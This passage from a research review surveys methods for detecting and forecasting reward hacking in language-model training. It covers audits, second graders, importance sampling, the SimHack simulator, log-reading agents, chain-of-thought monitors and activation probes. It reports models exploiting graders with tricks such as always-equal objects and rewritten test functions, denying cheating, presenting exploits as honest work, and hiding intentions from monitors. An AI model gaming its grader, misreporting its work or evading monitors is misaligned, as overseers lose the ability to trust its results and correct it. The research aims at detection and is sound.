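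Agents often began by gaining control of something the grader relied on, then used it to supply a false score (24 cases) or to make the evaluation pass by default (21 cases). They rarely attacked the score first. We would expect this order if agents examine their surroundings before exploiting them, but an agent could also make the first change for an innocent reason and notice the opportunity afterwards.

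About half of the annotators' notes in one set describe an attempt that relied on a feature of the workspace that the grader ignored. The annotators could tell only because records of the grader's output had survived. A transcript alone shows only what a model believes about its grader. Ordinary benchmark records almost never showed whether an attempt had affected the score.

### Cases that nobody notices

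METR found many of its cases by using software to search the models' chains of thought for signs of cheating. This method is more likely to find exploits that the model explains. If half of all exploits came with a written explanation, and reviewers caught 90 per cent of those but only 30 per cent of the rest, three quarters of the exploits they found would include an explanation. METR also looked for implausibly high scores, which reduces the problem but cannot catch an unexplained exploit that earns a believable score.

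Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72 per cent of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale. In the other 28 per cent, the transcript contains no direct evidence that the model understood the grader before exploiting it. The stated rationales may also be misleading, since Thaman found that models often presented exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

Automatic judges also miss cases. Gabor and colleagues report that METR's judge missed 16.7 per cent of exploits, which would be three of GPT-5's 18. But researchers can calculate a miss rate only from exploits found in some other way, so the rate leaves out any exploit that every method missed. Anthropic's first check of Opus 4.6's best single-agent BrowseComp run missed three unintended solutions, and the company corrected the score only after improving its method.

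More thorough auditing can find much more cheating. When Kouremetis audited every transcript, 37.1 per cent of passes under the ordinary prompt involved cheating. Earlier audits of a similar kind of task had made cheating look negligible, finding it in 0.3 per cent of logs and 3.4 per cent of successful attempts. Better auditing explains only part of the gap, because the models and samples also differed.

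Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, of five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on cybersecurity tasks, most would not admit to cheating when asked. Even manual review may miss cheating. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that staff read transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, but claims only that no cheating went uncaught "to the best of our knowledge".

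peralice nearly dismissed real cases in Fable 5.2's transcripts. An automatic grader had flagged several solutions as cheating, but the model's own descriptions were so convincing that the flags looked like errors. A closer reading showed that the numbers in the code differed from the ones the model claimed to have used. This matters more as obvious cheating becomes rarer. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on peralice's benchmark, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, and Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, describes a report of similar improvement in the newest models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.

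Two newer benchmarks rely on models' actions rather than their stated reasoning. *OWE-Bench* (2026) counts an exploit attempt only if the commands themselves show its purpose, because models vary widely in how much of their reasoning they reveal. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants two temptations in coding tasks, a hidden solution and readable test files, and records when a model opens either. This record shows when the model examined its grader, even if the model wrote nothing about it. The method cannot detect exploits that the researchers did not plant, so its rates are lower bounds.

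### One task and a whole training run

In the BrowseComp cases, Opus 4.6 found out about its grader before exploiting it, and said so in text that Anthropic could read. But a model may not learn things in the same order across training, and it normally loses what it works out within a task when the task ends. The excerpt from OpenAI's training run has the same limitation, because it doesn't show how often the model had already used the trick.

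In 18 separate BrowseComp runs, the model arrived at the same strategy, which suggests that it already tended to investigate the benchmark when the tasks began. Training may have rewarded similar investigations, or the model may have combined general persistence with what it had read about benchmarks. Anthropic could learn more by giving the same 18 questions to checkpoints from earlier in the model's training. If early checkpoints gave up honestly, later ones began to investigate the benchmark, and only the last ones obtained answers, the model would have learned these behaviors in the same order that they appear within a task.

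## Forecasting exploitation from sampled outputs and training logs

Engineers can look for exploitation without determining what a model knows. The simplest method is to regrade some answers that passed the training grader, using a more thorough grader. Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone cannot, in general, reveal exploitation, and the second grader supplies the knowledge of the task that the record lacks. Regrading works whether or not the model wrote anything about the tests, and it gives a direct count of exploits.

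### Marking the same answers twice

In a 2026 study of whether exploits can be predicted, EleutherAI used coding problems that each come with two validators. One has a single planted flaw, and the other is secure against all the planted flaws. An answer counts as an exploit if it passes the flawed validator and fails the secure one.

A model can cause such a disagreement just by writing poor code, without finding a trick. One validator had too few tests, so a program with an ordinary bug could pass. Another automatically passed any program that ran too slowly. EleutherAI left both validators out of its main analyses because models often triggered them this way.

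Deng and colleagues use a stricter rule to deal with this problem. In one of their environments, the prompt shows a few example tests, and the grader accepts any program that passes them. They count a program as a hack only if it passes every example and fails every other test. This separates programs that only list the example answers from partly correct algorithms, which go into their own category.

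In their other environment, the model can write its own `run_tests` function, which they call harmful if it accepts a placeholder that always returns 0, rejects a known correct solution, or checks less than the full test suite. Their hacking rate therefore includes failed attempts and correct solutions that come with harmful tests. For example, the broken test function that Phi-4-mini wrote at step 5 in Wu and Tang's experiment would count as harmful because it rejects correct solutions.

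When exploits are rare, even a small error rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 is an exploit and that the second grader wrongly flags one honest answer in 1,000. In 100,000 answers, it will flag about 10 exploits and 100 honest answers, so ten flags in eleven will be wrong. Someone therefore has to read the flagged answers before relying on the count.

A second grader's scores also have to stay out of the reward. Once they affect training, the model trains against both graders and can learn to exploit whatever they both miss.

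### How many rollouts a warning needs

If each rollout is an exploit with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ rollouts include at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If a model exploits the grader in a fraction $p$ of rollouts, about $3/p$ rollouts are needed for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one exploit. Estimating $p$ with a standard error of 20 per cent of its value takes about 25 exploits, or $25/p$ rollouts.

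| Exploit rate | Rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing one | Training steps at 512 rollouts per step | Rollouts to measure the rate to within about 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 1 | 2,500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6 | 25,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 59 | 250,000 |

A sample without any exploits is only weakly reassuring. If $n$ rollouts contain none, the exploit rate is probably below $3/n$, but it may be close to that limit. A run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts per step produces 51,200 rollouts. To show before training that the model's starting rate implies fewer than one expected exploit in the whole run, engineers would need about 154,000 rollouts without an exploit, three times as many as the run produces.

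Training already generates the rollouts, so the only extra work is running the second grader. Under the growth equation used earlier, with $k = 0.05$, an exploit that starts at 0.01 per cent of answers reaches half of them near step 184. Checking all 512 rollouts per step with the second grader would probably catch the first exploit by about step 28. Checking only 16 per step would probably catch one by about step 92, which is still 92 steps before the exploit reaches half of all answers.

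Counting exploits could have given an earlier warning than Beigi and colleagues' knowledge score. The score passed its threshold near step 124, but their sorting trace shows an exploit at step 40 that a fuller set of tests would have caught.

A first exploit shows that the grader has a gap and that the model sometimes uses it, which may be reason enough to fix the grader. But it isn't enough to predict whether the exploit will spread within 100 steps or stay rare for the rest of the run.

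### Estimating rates too low to count

EleutherAI used importance sampling to estimate exploit rates that were too low to measure by counting exploits directly. This technique makes a rare event more common in the sample, then corrects the estimate for that change.

The researchers finetuned a copy of the model they were studying, called the donor, on problems followed by an exploit with no reasoning in between. When the donor was allowed to reason again, about 34 per cent of its answers were successful exploits, and its reasoning usually showed that it intended them. The researchers then put the first few words of that reasoning at the start of the original model's reasoning and let the original model continue.

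The model exploits the validator far more often after such an opening than it would unprompted, because it would rarely begin that way by itself. The correction weights each exploit by how natural its opening is. For one problem, the estimated exploit rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts and $y_i$ is the opening used in attempt $i$. $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt was an exploit and 0 otherwise. $p(y_i)$ and $q(y_i)$ are the probabilities that the model and the donor, respectively, would produce that opening.

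At the first checkpoint, 4.1 per cent of attempts with five-word openings led to exploits. The openings had an average log-probability of −15.8 under the model, which corresponds to a probability of about one in seven million. Suppose every opening had this average log-probability and the donor gave each one −9.8. Each exploit would then have a weight of $e^{-6}$, or about 0.0025, and the estimated exploit rate would be 0.041 × 0.0025, or about one in 10,000. A thousand attempts with such openings would produce about 41 exploits for estimating the rate, whereas direct sampling would need about 30,000 attempts for a good chance of seeing one.

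The openings have to resemble the model's own reasoning. EleutherAI also tried five-word openings from a donor in a different model family, Qwen. These led to exploits almost as often as openings from the same-family donor, in 3.8 per cent of attempts, but their average log-probability was −44.5, making them about three trillion times less likely. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average log-probability between the two, at −28.8, but only 0.5 per cent of them led to exploits.

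### Where the estimates went wrong

EleutherAI compared its estimates with the exploit rates it measured by sampling answers without any added opening.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by a factor of roughly 100 to 100,000. The measured rate at checkpoint 1 is uncertain because it is based on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts. The true rate could be several times higher or lower, but that cannot explain a 100,000-fold error.

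The formula is correct on average if the donor can produce every opening the model can. But if most real exploits follow openings that the donor almost never produces, a sample of ordinary size will miss them, and the estimate will be much too low. Occasionally an attempt gets an enormous weight, and the estimate can then be far too high, even above 100 per cent.

The method did better on four kinds of exploit that never appeared in direct sampling before checkpoint 25. At that checkpoint, it estimated their rate at 0.081 per cent, and the measured rate was 0.099 per cent. But if each of the 62 problems got 64 attempts, the measured rate is based on only about four exploits. The method also estimated rates for earlier checkpoints, where direct sampling found none of these exploits. Its estimates could be most useful there, but nobody can check them, because finding no exploits in about 4,000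 attempts shows only that the rate was probably below 0.08 per cent.

### Predicting which exploits will spread

An estimate can be badly wrong and still rise before exploitation increases. EleutherAI therefore tested whether its trend over the first two or three checkpoints predicted which kinds of exploit would later exceed 10 per cent of answers. Of the 16 cases, eight came from the model trained on exploits, and six of those passed 10 per cent. None of the eight from training on unrelated data did.

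The table gives the AUC, which is the same measure as AUROC.

| Basis of the prediction | First two checkpoints | First three checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Openings from a donor copied from the model | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Openings from an unrelated donor | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Openings written by Claude | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Probability of example exploits, without reasoning | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The AUC of 1.00 is less impressive than it looks, because a method that could only recognise the model trained on exploits would score about 0.90. AUC is the share of pairs in which the case that later passed 10 per cent ranks above the one that did not. In 48 of the 60 pairs here, the two cases come from differently trained models. The method would get those 48 right and, by guessing, about half of the other 12, for a total of about 54 out of 60.

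To get the other 12 right as well, the method had to rank both exploits that stayed rare below all six that spread. A random ranking would do this one time in 28. This is mild evidence that the method can tell which exploits will spread within a single model. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the odds suggest because EleutherAI compared several methods at two cutoffs.

EleutherAI is cautious for similar reasons. It describes the task as much easier than predicting exploitation within one reinforcement learning run, and notes that only two cases from the exploit-trained model did not pass the threshold. The training and test exploits were also similar in style and format, while the control data looked quite different. In a real run, a model might also find an exploit that the monitoring does not cover.

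The comparison also omits the most obvious baseline, the trend in directly counted exploits. The measured rate rose tenfold between checkpoints 1 and 6, then another 50% by checkpoint 15. The estimated rate fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15. Direct counting needs many more samples, but it might have predicted the outcome just as well.

### Early exploits that look accidental

The estimates failed early on because they assumed that a model reasons about an exploit before writing it. EleutherAI checked this assumption by taking exploits found through direct sampling and searching the reasoning behind them for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

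| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no exploit words | Typical position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

The figure for checkpoint 6 is three of four exploits, which is too small a sample to support much of a conclusion. The later drop, from 35 of 56 exploits to 32 of 192, is much better supported. EleutherAI concludes that most early exploits looked accidental, with harmless reasoning that happened to end in exploitative code, and that exploits began to look deliberate only later.

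The selection-first account predicts this order. This evidence is the most direct so far on what early exploits look like, but it has two weaknesses.

The model may have known something about the grader even though the listed words were missing. Every problem statement contained a disguised hint about the flaw, as in the group's other experiments. For example, one validator accepted the text "ERROR_CODE_42" as a correct result. A model that read about this code in the problem statement might return it because it looked like part of the specification. It would then know what the grader accepts without seeing anything to exploit or using any of the listed words.

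The larger weakness is that EleutherAI trained GPT-OSS 20B to imitate exploits instead of using reinforcement learning. Imitation makes exploitative code more likely even if that code has never scored well, whereas reinforcement learning also strengthens whatever reasoning came before a rewarded exploit. Harmless reasoning might therefore persist for longer in a reinforcement learning run. To find out, researchers could save every rollout from such a run, use a second grader to find the first few hundred exploits, and read the reasoning behind each one.

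### Simulating a run before training

Before a training run begins, SimHack, the October 2026 simulator by Deng and colleagues, forecasts when hacking will become dominant. For each training problem, it tracks only the probabilities that the model will answer correctly, hack, or do something else, without simulating the network's weights.

The starting probabilities come from sampling the untrained model. At each simulated step, the program selects the problems that the real run would use, draws random outcomes for them from the current probabilities, and updates the probabilities according to

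$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

Here $S_t$ contains the probabilities at step $t$, $B_t$ contains the outcomes just drawn, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The term $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has, and $\beta$ adds new ones. The researchers fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to records of real runs. In practice, the program applies the update to log-odds and weights each outcome by its advantage, as GRPO does.

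An outcome on one problem can also change the probabilities for all the others through the update. Suppose the model answers some problem correctly 20 per cent of the time and hacks it 0.1 per cent of the time. If hacks on other problems raise the log-odds of hacking this one, relative to the "something else" category, by 0.5 in each of ten steps, the chance of a hack reaches about 13 per cent, even if the model has never hacked this problem before.

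In the environment with visible example tests, SimHack ranked a grid-colouring problem as the one whose hacks spread most strongly. The sample hack returned fixed answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others. Early in training, such hard-coded answers were much rarer than honest but wrong programs, but they eventually dominated. The most frequent failure in an early log may therefore not be the one that spreads.

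### How accurate the forecasts were

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs with 33 recipes, totalling more than 19.3 million rollouts. For the main test, they fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then forecast hacking in a model with 4 billion parameters under eight recipes. They ran each of these recipes ten times to see when hacking reached 50 per cent of rollouts. As a comparison, they used five of each recipe's ten real runs to predict the other five.

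| Forecast based on | Error in median onset | Loss for early onsets | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 8.3% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 7.9% | 0.85 |

SimHack predicts the recipe better than real runs of it do, partly because chance affects both the five runs used for prediction and the five used to test the prediction. If the first five happen to have late onsets, the other five will tend to have early ones. A forecast at the centre of all ten would have roughly half the error of one based on five, or about 11.8 per cent. SimHack does about as well as that, which is still a strong result for a program fitted to a smaller model.

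Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one recipe, which used a low learning rate. Hacking probably never reached 50 per cent in those runs, and Deng and colleagues record the final step as the onset in such cases. Without that recipe, the average errors would be 12.9 per cent for SimHack and 26.9 per cent for the real runs.

For early warning, the median matters less than the runs in which hacking takes over soonest. The early-onset column scores forecasts of the step by which a fifth of runs have passed 50 per cent, and it penalises a late forecast four times as heavily as one that is early by the same amount. On this measure, SimHack was barely better than five real runs.

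SimHack also takes little compute to use once it has been fitted. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model. But the starting probabilities came from 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems, or about a million rollouts, roughly 20 times as many as a typical run of the larger model generates. A behaviour that occurs in 0.01 per cent of answers would appear about 100 times in a sample of that size.

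Even a well-measured starting rate was not enough to predict onset, because some models that hacked more before training took longer to reach a hacking rate of 50 per cent. Onset also depended on the training recipe. Sampling more rollouts per problem made onset earlier, probably because the model was more likely to discover the hack. Putting easy problems first also made it earlier, perhaps because this grouped the hard problems at the end, where there were few correct answers to reinforce instead of hacks.

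The researchers then used SimHack to choose four problem orders that should delay hacking. In real training, hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average with these orders than with four comparison orders. Some of that delay may come from avoiding bad orders, since one comparison order put the most hackable problems first and another began with the easy ones. Hacking still eventually took over with the chosen orders, but engineers could train for longer before it did.

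### Forecasting without measuring knowledge

SimHack predicts onset from how often the model hacks, how those hacks score and how they spread between problems. It uses no information about what the model knows about its grader. A measure of grader knowledge meant to give early warning should therefore have to improve on such a forecast. Researchers could test Beigi and colleagues' joint score by adding it to the simulator and checking whether the forecast error falls.

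The forecasts do not rule out that knowledge plays a part in exploitation. If a model works out partway through a run that its tests can be replaced, hacks should become more likely on many problems at once. SimHack would represent this as hacks spreading strongly between problems, but it would represent a habit that generalises without any understanding in the same way.

The method needs a detector that reliably recognises the exploit, and reference runs in which exploitation has already spread on the same set of problems. It is useful for a known weakness that engineers cannot easily remove, but it cannot forecast an exploit that nobody has seen.

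### Finding the start of exploitation in a log

Many tasks have no fuller test suite, and engineers may not know which exploit to look for. For this situation, Wang and colleagues built an agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing the training log. They tested it on the runs where they had planted biases in a language-model judge. They gave the agent each training step's prompts, answers and scores, as well as the marking rubric, but didn't tell it which bias they had planted or how much of a score came from that bias.

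The agent first compares answers from early and late in training. If the late answers share a suspicious feature, it counts how often that feature appears, narrows down when it became common, and reads high-scoring answers from around that time. It raises an alarm only if a suspicion remains after these checks.

Wang and colleagues compared the agent with a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought one step at a time. The table shows when exploitation began according to each method.

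| Dataset and rewarded feature | Reference onset (range) | Log-reading agent | Chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, words | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | Missed |
| HealthBench, words | 91 (91–95) | 86 | Missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | Missed |

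The agent's date was within the reference range in four runs and at most six steps outside it in the other two. The chain-of-thought monitor missed exploitation in all three HealthBench runs, as did a version that was also given the scores.

The type of exploit probably explains much of this. A kind closing remark after medical advice looks harmless in any single answer. It becomes suspicious only when nearly every answer has one and earlier answers did not. A monitor that reads each step separately cannot make that comparison, and the model may have had no reason to write about the remark in its chain of thought.

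The agent dated the onset by comparing early and late answers, so this also isn't early warning. It had the finished log, including hundreds of steps in which the exploit was already common. An accurate onset date is useful afterwards, because engineers can return to a checkpoint from before it. To test whether the agent can give early warning, researchers would have to show it the log only up to step 50, then up to step 60 and so on, and record when it first detected the problem.

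That test would also need runs without exploitation. All six runs in the comparison became exploitative, so the results don't give a false-alarm rate. The chain-of-thought monitor dated the self-praise on VerInstruct 146 steps too early, which counts as an error here. In live monitoring, the same alarm might be a valuable warning, or the monitor might raise it in any run. Two of the combinations that Wang and colleagues trained never led to exploitation, and those would be good ones to test first.

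### Reading the chain of thought during training

Chain-of-thought monitoring works better when the exploit takes some planning. Baker and colleagues developed the approach at OpenAI in 2025, using training runs like the one in which a model wrote that it was looking for the "simplest hack". OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a short summary of the work, reports that a language model can detect exploits by reading another model's chains of thought during training. The monitor doesn't need a better way to mark the task, as a second grader would, and it may catch an exploit that nobody thought to test for.

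In EleutherAI's experiment, a search for exploit words would have missed 62.5 per cent of the accidental exploits at checkpoint 15. But a monitor doesn't need to catch every exploit to raise an alarm. At that checkpoint's exploit rate, a training step of 512 rollouts would contain about 2.3 exploits, including about 0.9 with a suspicious word, so a monitor that checked every rollout could find its first case within a few steps. The misses matter more if engineers use the monitor to measure the exploit rate or to remove exploits from training, because the missed exploits would continue to earn reward.

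OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a monitoring system with four layers: activation probes, a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People then respond to what the system finds. The company monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training among its main methods, alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits.

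Layering checks helps reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, a check with an error rate of one in 1,000 produced ten false alarms for every real exploit. If a second check with the same error rate reviewed those cases and its mistakes were independent, it would remove almost all the false alarms. But language models that read the same transcript may make the same mistakes, so a layer that uses different evidence, such as a second grader's score, should help more than another model reading the transcript.

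OpenAI's system is meant to let people intervene before an incident gets worse, not to forecast a rise in exploitation. OpenAI could also use the same records for forecasting if it tracked how often its monitors found attempted exploits at each training step.

Penalising the content of a model's written reasoning during training generally makes that reasoning less informative. OpenAI found that when it penalised "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour remained and models learned to hide their intentions.

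Monitoring may also become harder without any such penalty. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports on two properties that could make a model's reasoning less useful to a monitor. One is the ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning, which improves as base models get better at predicting text. The other is the ability to control what the reasoning contains, which reinforcement learning can increase. Both are imperfect measures, but OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which is based on testing models before release, also finds that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

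An exploit can therefore lack any written warning either because the model did not plan it, as may happen early in training, or because a more capable model planned it without needing to write the plan down. A chain-of-thought monitor would miss the exploit in both cases because the written reasoning looks harmless, but a second grader could still catch it. Engineers who run both on the same rollouts can calculate what share of confirmed exploits the monitor missed. If that share grows from one model to the next, they can no longer rely on the chain of thought as much.

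## Detecting exploitation from a model's internal activity

An additional grader can mark an answer only after the model has finished it, and a chain-of-thought monitor can catch a plan only if the model writes it down. In principle, a monitor that reads activations avoids both limits, because the network computes activations at every token, whatever the text contains. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives two reasons why Anthropic considers such monitors increasingly urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

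Most published activation monitors detect an exploit while the model is writing it. Engineers who want to fix a grader before exploitation becomes common need a signal from earlier in the training run, and few studies have looked for one.

### Building a monitor and testing it fairly

To build a monitor, researchers first collect responses and label them as exploits or honest work. They run the model over this text, record its activations at every token in one or more layers, and fit a classifier to the recordings. A linear probe gives token $t$ the score

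$$s_t = \sigma(w^{\top}h_t + b)$$

where $h_t$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are values that the probe learns, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. To judge a whole response, the monitor combines the token scores, for instance by averaging them or by counting how many are high. Finally, the researchers choose a threshold for the alarm and test the monitor on responses they did not use for fitting.

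Most studies report the AUROC, which does not depend on any one threshold, so a monitor with an excellent AUROC can still raise too many false alarms in use.

A fair test must also compare the monitor with other methods, most importantly a simple check of the output, such as a text search for the exploit. If the search finds the same exploits as the monitor, reading the activations has not improved detection.

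In another comparison, the researchers randomly shuffle the "exploit" and "honest" labels and fit the probe again. Its AUROC on new examples should fall to about 0.5. If it stays much higher, the experiment probably has a flaw, such as the same problems appearing in both the training and test data.

An early-warning monitor must also use only data from before the exploit appears. Beigi and colleagues' activation directions do not meet this requirement because they came from step 200.

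### A probe that a text search could match

A small 2026 experiment shows how much these comparisons matter. A researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to evaluate arithmetic expressions, and planted a bug in the grader. The grader accepted the correct answer, but also the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. For 25 − 12 − 18, it would accept both −5 and 55.

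The model never found the bug on its own. The researcher then printed the wrong number in the prompt as a previous attempt's answer, added an example that copied it, and lengthened the expressions to eight terms. With this help, the exploit rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent in about five training steps, and accuracy fell from 64 per cent to 0.

The researcher sampled answers from the trained model, fitted probes to tell copied answers from honest ones, and compared them with simpler detectors.

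| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation over the answer | 0.998 |
| Probe on the first few tokens of the answer | 0.996 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.565 |
| Size of the number given as the answer | 0.98 |
| Probability the model gave its own output | 0.91 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | 0.54 |

A program that checked whether the answer matched the number in the prompt was right every time, so the probe's score of 0.998, though real, has no practical value. Its score of 0.996 from the first few tokens doesn't provide early warning either, because a copied answer is only a few tokens long.

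Before the answer began, the probe did barely better than the one with shuffled labels. The researcher concludes that the model settles on copying while it generates the answer. But the probe would score low even if the model represented the shortcut clearly in advance. For example, if the model copies the number in half of its attempts at every problem, chance decides which attempts are exploits, and a probe applied to the prompt could not predict them. A probe meant for early warning should instead predict how often a checkpoint will exploit a problem, which this experiment did not try.

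The researcher also tried to produce a better-disguised exploit, the kind that might have justified a probe, by requiring at least four lines of working. The grader did not check these lines, so the model could have written fake steps and then copied the number. That kind of exploit never appeared, and the exploit rate stayed near zero apart from one brief rise to 6 per cent. Accuracy improved from 78 to 91 per cent.

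These results come from single training runs of one very small model on one artificial task. A larger model might well find disguised exploits. The main lesson is that a probe adds little when engineers can compute the right answer and is more useful when they can't, such as when the grader is a language model that rewards style.

### A monitor prepared on an earlier model

Ustaomeroglu and Qu built their monitor from data that would have been available before exploitation became common. Their starting model, GPT-OSS-20B, hardly ever exploited its grader, so they had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, write examples of what exploitation might look like. They kept 1,035 examples for coding problems whose grader had the three pytest weaknesses. In 534 the writer carries out a trick, in 247 it considers one but rejects it, and in 254 it solves the problem without mentioning any. Without the 247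 examples of rejected tricks, the monitor might have learned to react whenever the text mentioned a trick.

The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B over these texts and trained the monitor on the resulting activations. Unlike a linear probe, the monitor takes earlier tokens into account. A small network compresses the activations of all the tokens so far into a summary $z_t$ of 128 numbers, and it learns by minimising

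$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{T}} \lVert T(z_t)-\bar z_{t+1}\rVert_1 \;+\; \frac{0.1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal{M}} \ell\big(\sigma(z_{t,0}),\,y_t\big)$$

The first term covers the tokens $\mathcal{T}$ that have a successor. For each one, a second small network $T$ predicts the next summary, $\bar z_{t+1}$, from the current one. This favours summaries that contain information about the reasoning that follows. The second term covers the labelled tokens $\mathcal{M}$ and trains the first number in the summary, $z_{t,0}$, to match the label $y_t$, which is 1 where the text adopts or carries out an exploit and 0 elsewhere. The function $\ell$ measures the error. The monitor's score for a token is $\sigma(z_{t,0})$.

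The researchers then froze the monitor and applied it to a version of the same model that Golechha and colleagues had trained with reinforcement learning for 360 steps. The prompt described the three tricks and told the model not to use them. The original model had used a trick in 5 of 1,995 responses (0.25 per cent), while the later version did so in 970 (about 49 per cent).

On 553 responses from the later version, the frozen monitor separated exploit tokens from other tokens with an AUROC of 0.995, and exploiting responses from the rest with an AUROC of 0.997. It did better than a linear probe or a difference of averages prepared from the same data. When set to flag any response with at least 20 tokens scoring above 0.7, it caught all 278 exploiting responses and flagged 14 of the other 275, though ten of those 14 contained reasoning about exploits. In one, the model had settled on the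 always-equal object but stopped before writing its answer.

Preparing the monitor early made little difference to its accuracy. Monitors trained on the later version's own responses, or on its activations, also caught every exploiting response and raised a similar number of false alarms. A monitor can therefore still work after a round of training without being rebuilt, although the test covered only one update and one random seed.

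The preparation drew partly on the later version. The researchers had read some of its responses before designing the instructions for the invented examples, and they looked at its outputs when choosing the threshold for whole responses.

The study also doesn't compare its probe with simply reading the text, the comparison that undermined the arithmetic probe. Fixed rules labeled whole responses by searching the final answer for the three tricks, so a text search using the same rules would have scored perfectly by definition. For the reasoning, a language model read the text and marked the exploit passages, which often name the trick openly. The results show that the activations contain this information, but not that they would reveal anything a reader of the text would miss.

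A text search would also have found these exploits early in training. The training recipe uses 64 responses per step, so a starting rate of 0.25 per cent gives about one exploit every six steps. Someone searching every response for the three tricks would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding one within 19 steps.

The monitor would have raised many false alarms at that stage. If it flagged 5 per cent of honest responses, as it did in the test, 10,000 responses would produce about 25 real exploits and 500 false alarms. There might have been fewer false alarms, because the original model probably wrote about exploits less often than the later one.

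Exploits that engineers did not expect are harder to detect. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* tested a probe for detecting facts that a model invented in short biographies because the grader rewarded detail. The probe caught 68 per cent of the cases in its training data, but only about 30 per cent of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

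### How early in a response the signal appears

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also examined whether the model's internal state changes before it begins to exploit the grader. For this they used a second version of the monitor, trained without any labels, and sorted its summaries of the later model's responses into 64 clusters. They then found the groups of clusters in which most labelled tokens belonged to exploits. For each token, they calculated

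$$a_t = \max_{k\in H}\cos(x_t,c_k)-\max_{k\notin H}\cos(x_t,c_k)$$

where $x_t$ is the summary after centring and scaling, $c_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$, and $H$ is the set of clusters associated with exploits. A positive value means that the nearest cluster is one of these.

The researchers lined up the 278 exploiting responses at the first token labelled as exploitation and averaged $a_t$ at each position before and after it. The average rose before that token. They do not report how much earlier the rise began, and they could not have observed a lead longer than 400 tokens (roughly 300 words) because they measured only that far back. The average also rose early among the 205 responses with at least 400 earlier tokens, so the rise was not just a result of responses with fewer earlier tokens dropping out of the average.

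This lead is within a single response, so the lead in training steps is zero. Engineers also could not have prepared this measurement before the exploitation began, because the clusters came from a model that was already exploiting its grader.

Even within the response, the model may already have been writing about the exploit when the signal rose. The first labelled token marks where the model commits to an exploit, and passages where it only considers one do not count. A model could spend 200 tokens considering the always-equal object before deciding to use it, and a reader of the text would have noticed just as early. One of the two groups of clusters used in the calculation also covers innocent reasoning about the tests, such as checking the output format. Lining up the responses at the first mention of any exploit would show whether the activations change before the text does.

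### Detecting models that learned from exploits

Wilhelm and colleagues examined timing in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-7B. They finetuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions, another on answers that exploit weak scoring rules, and four more on mixtures in which 5, 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the examples were exploits.

The monitor uses sparse autoencoders with about 8,000 features for each of the last four layers. Linear classifiers turn these features into a score for each token, and the monitor flags a response if the average score is at least 0.5. The researchers trained it only on the two unmixed versions of each model, so the mixtures tested whether it worked on versions it had not seen.

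They compared the flags with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, using the F1 score. If $P$ is the share of flags that are correct and $R$ is the share of exploits that the monitor flags, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

| Exploits in the finetuning data | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
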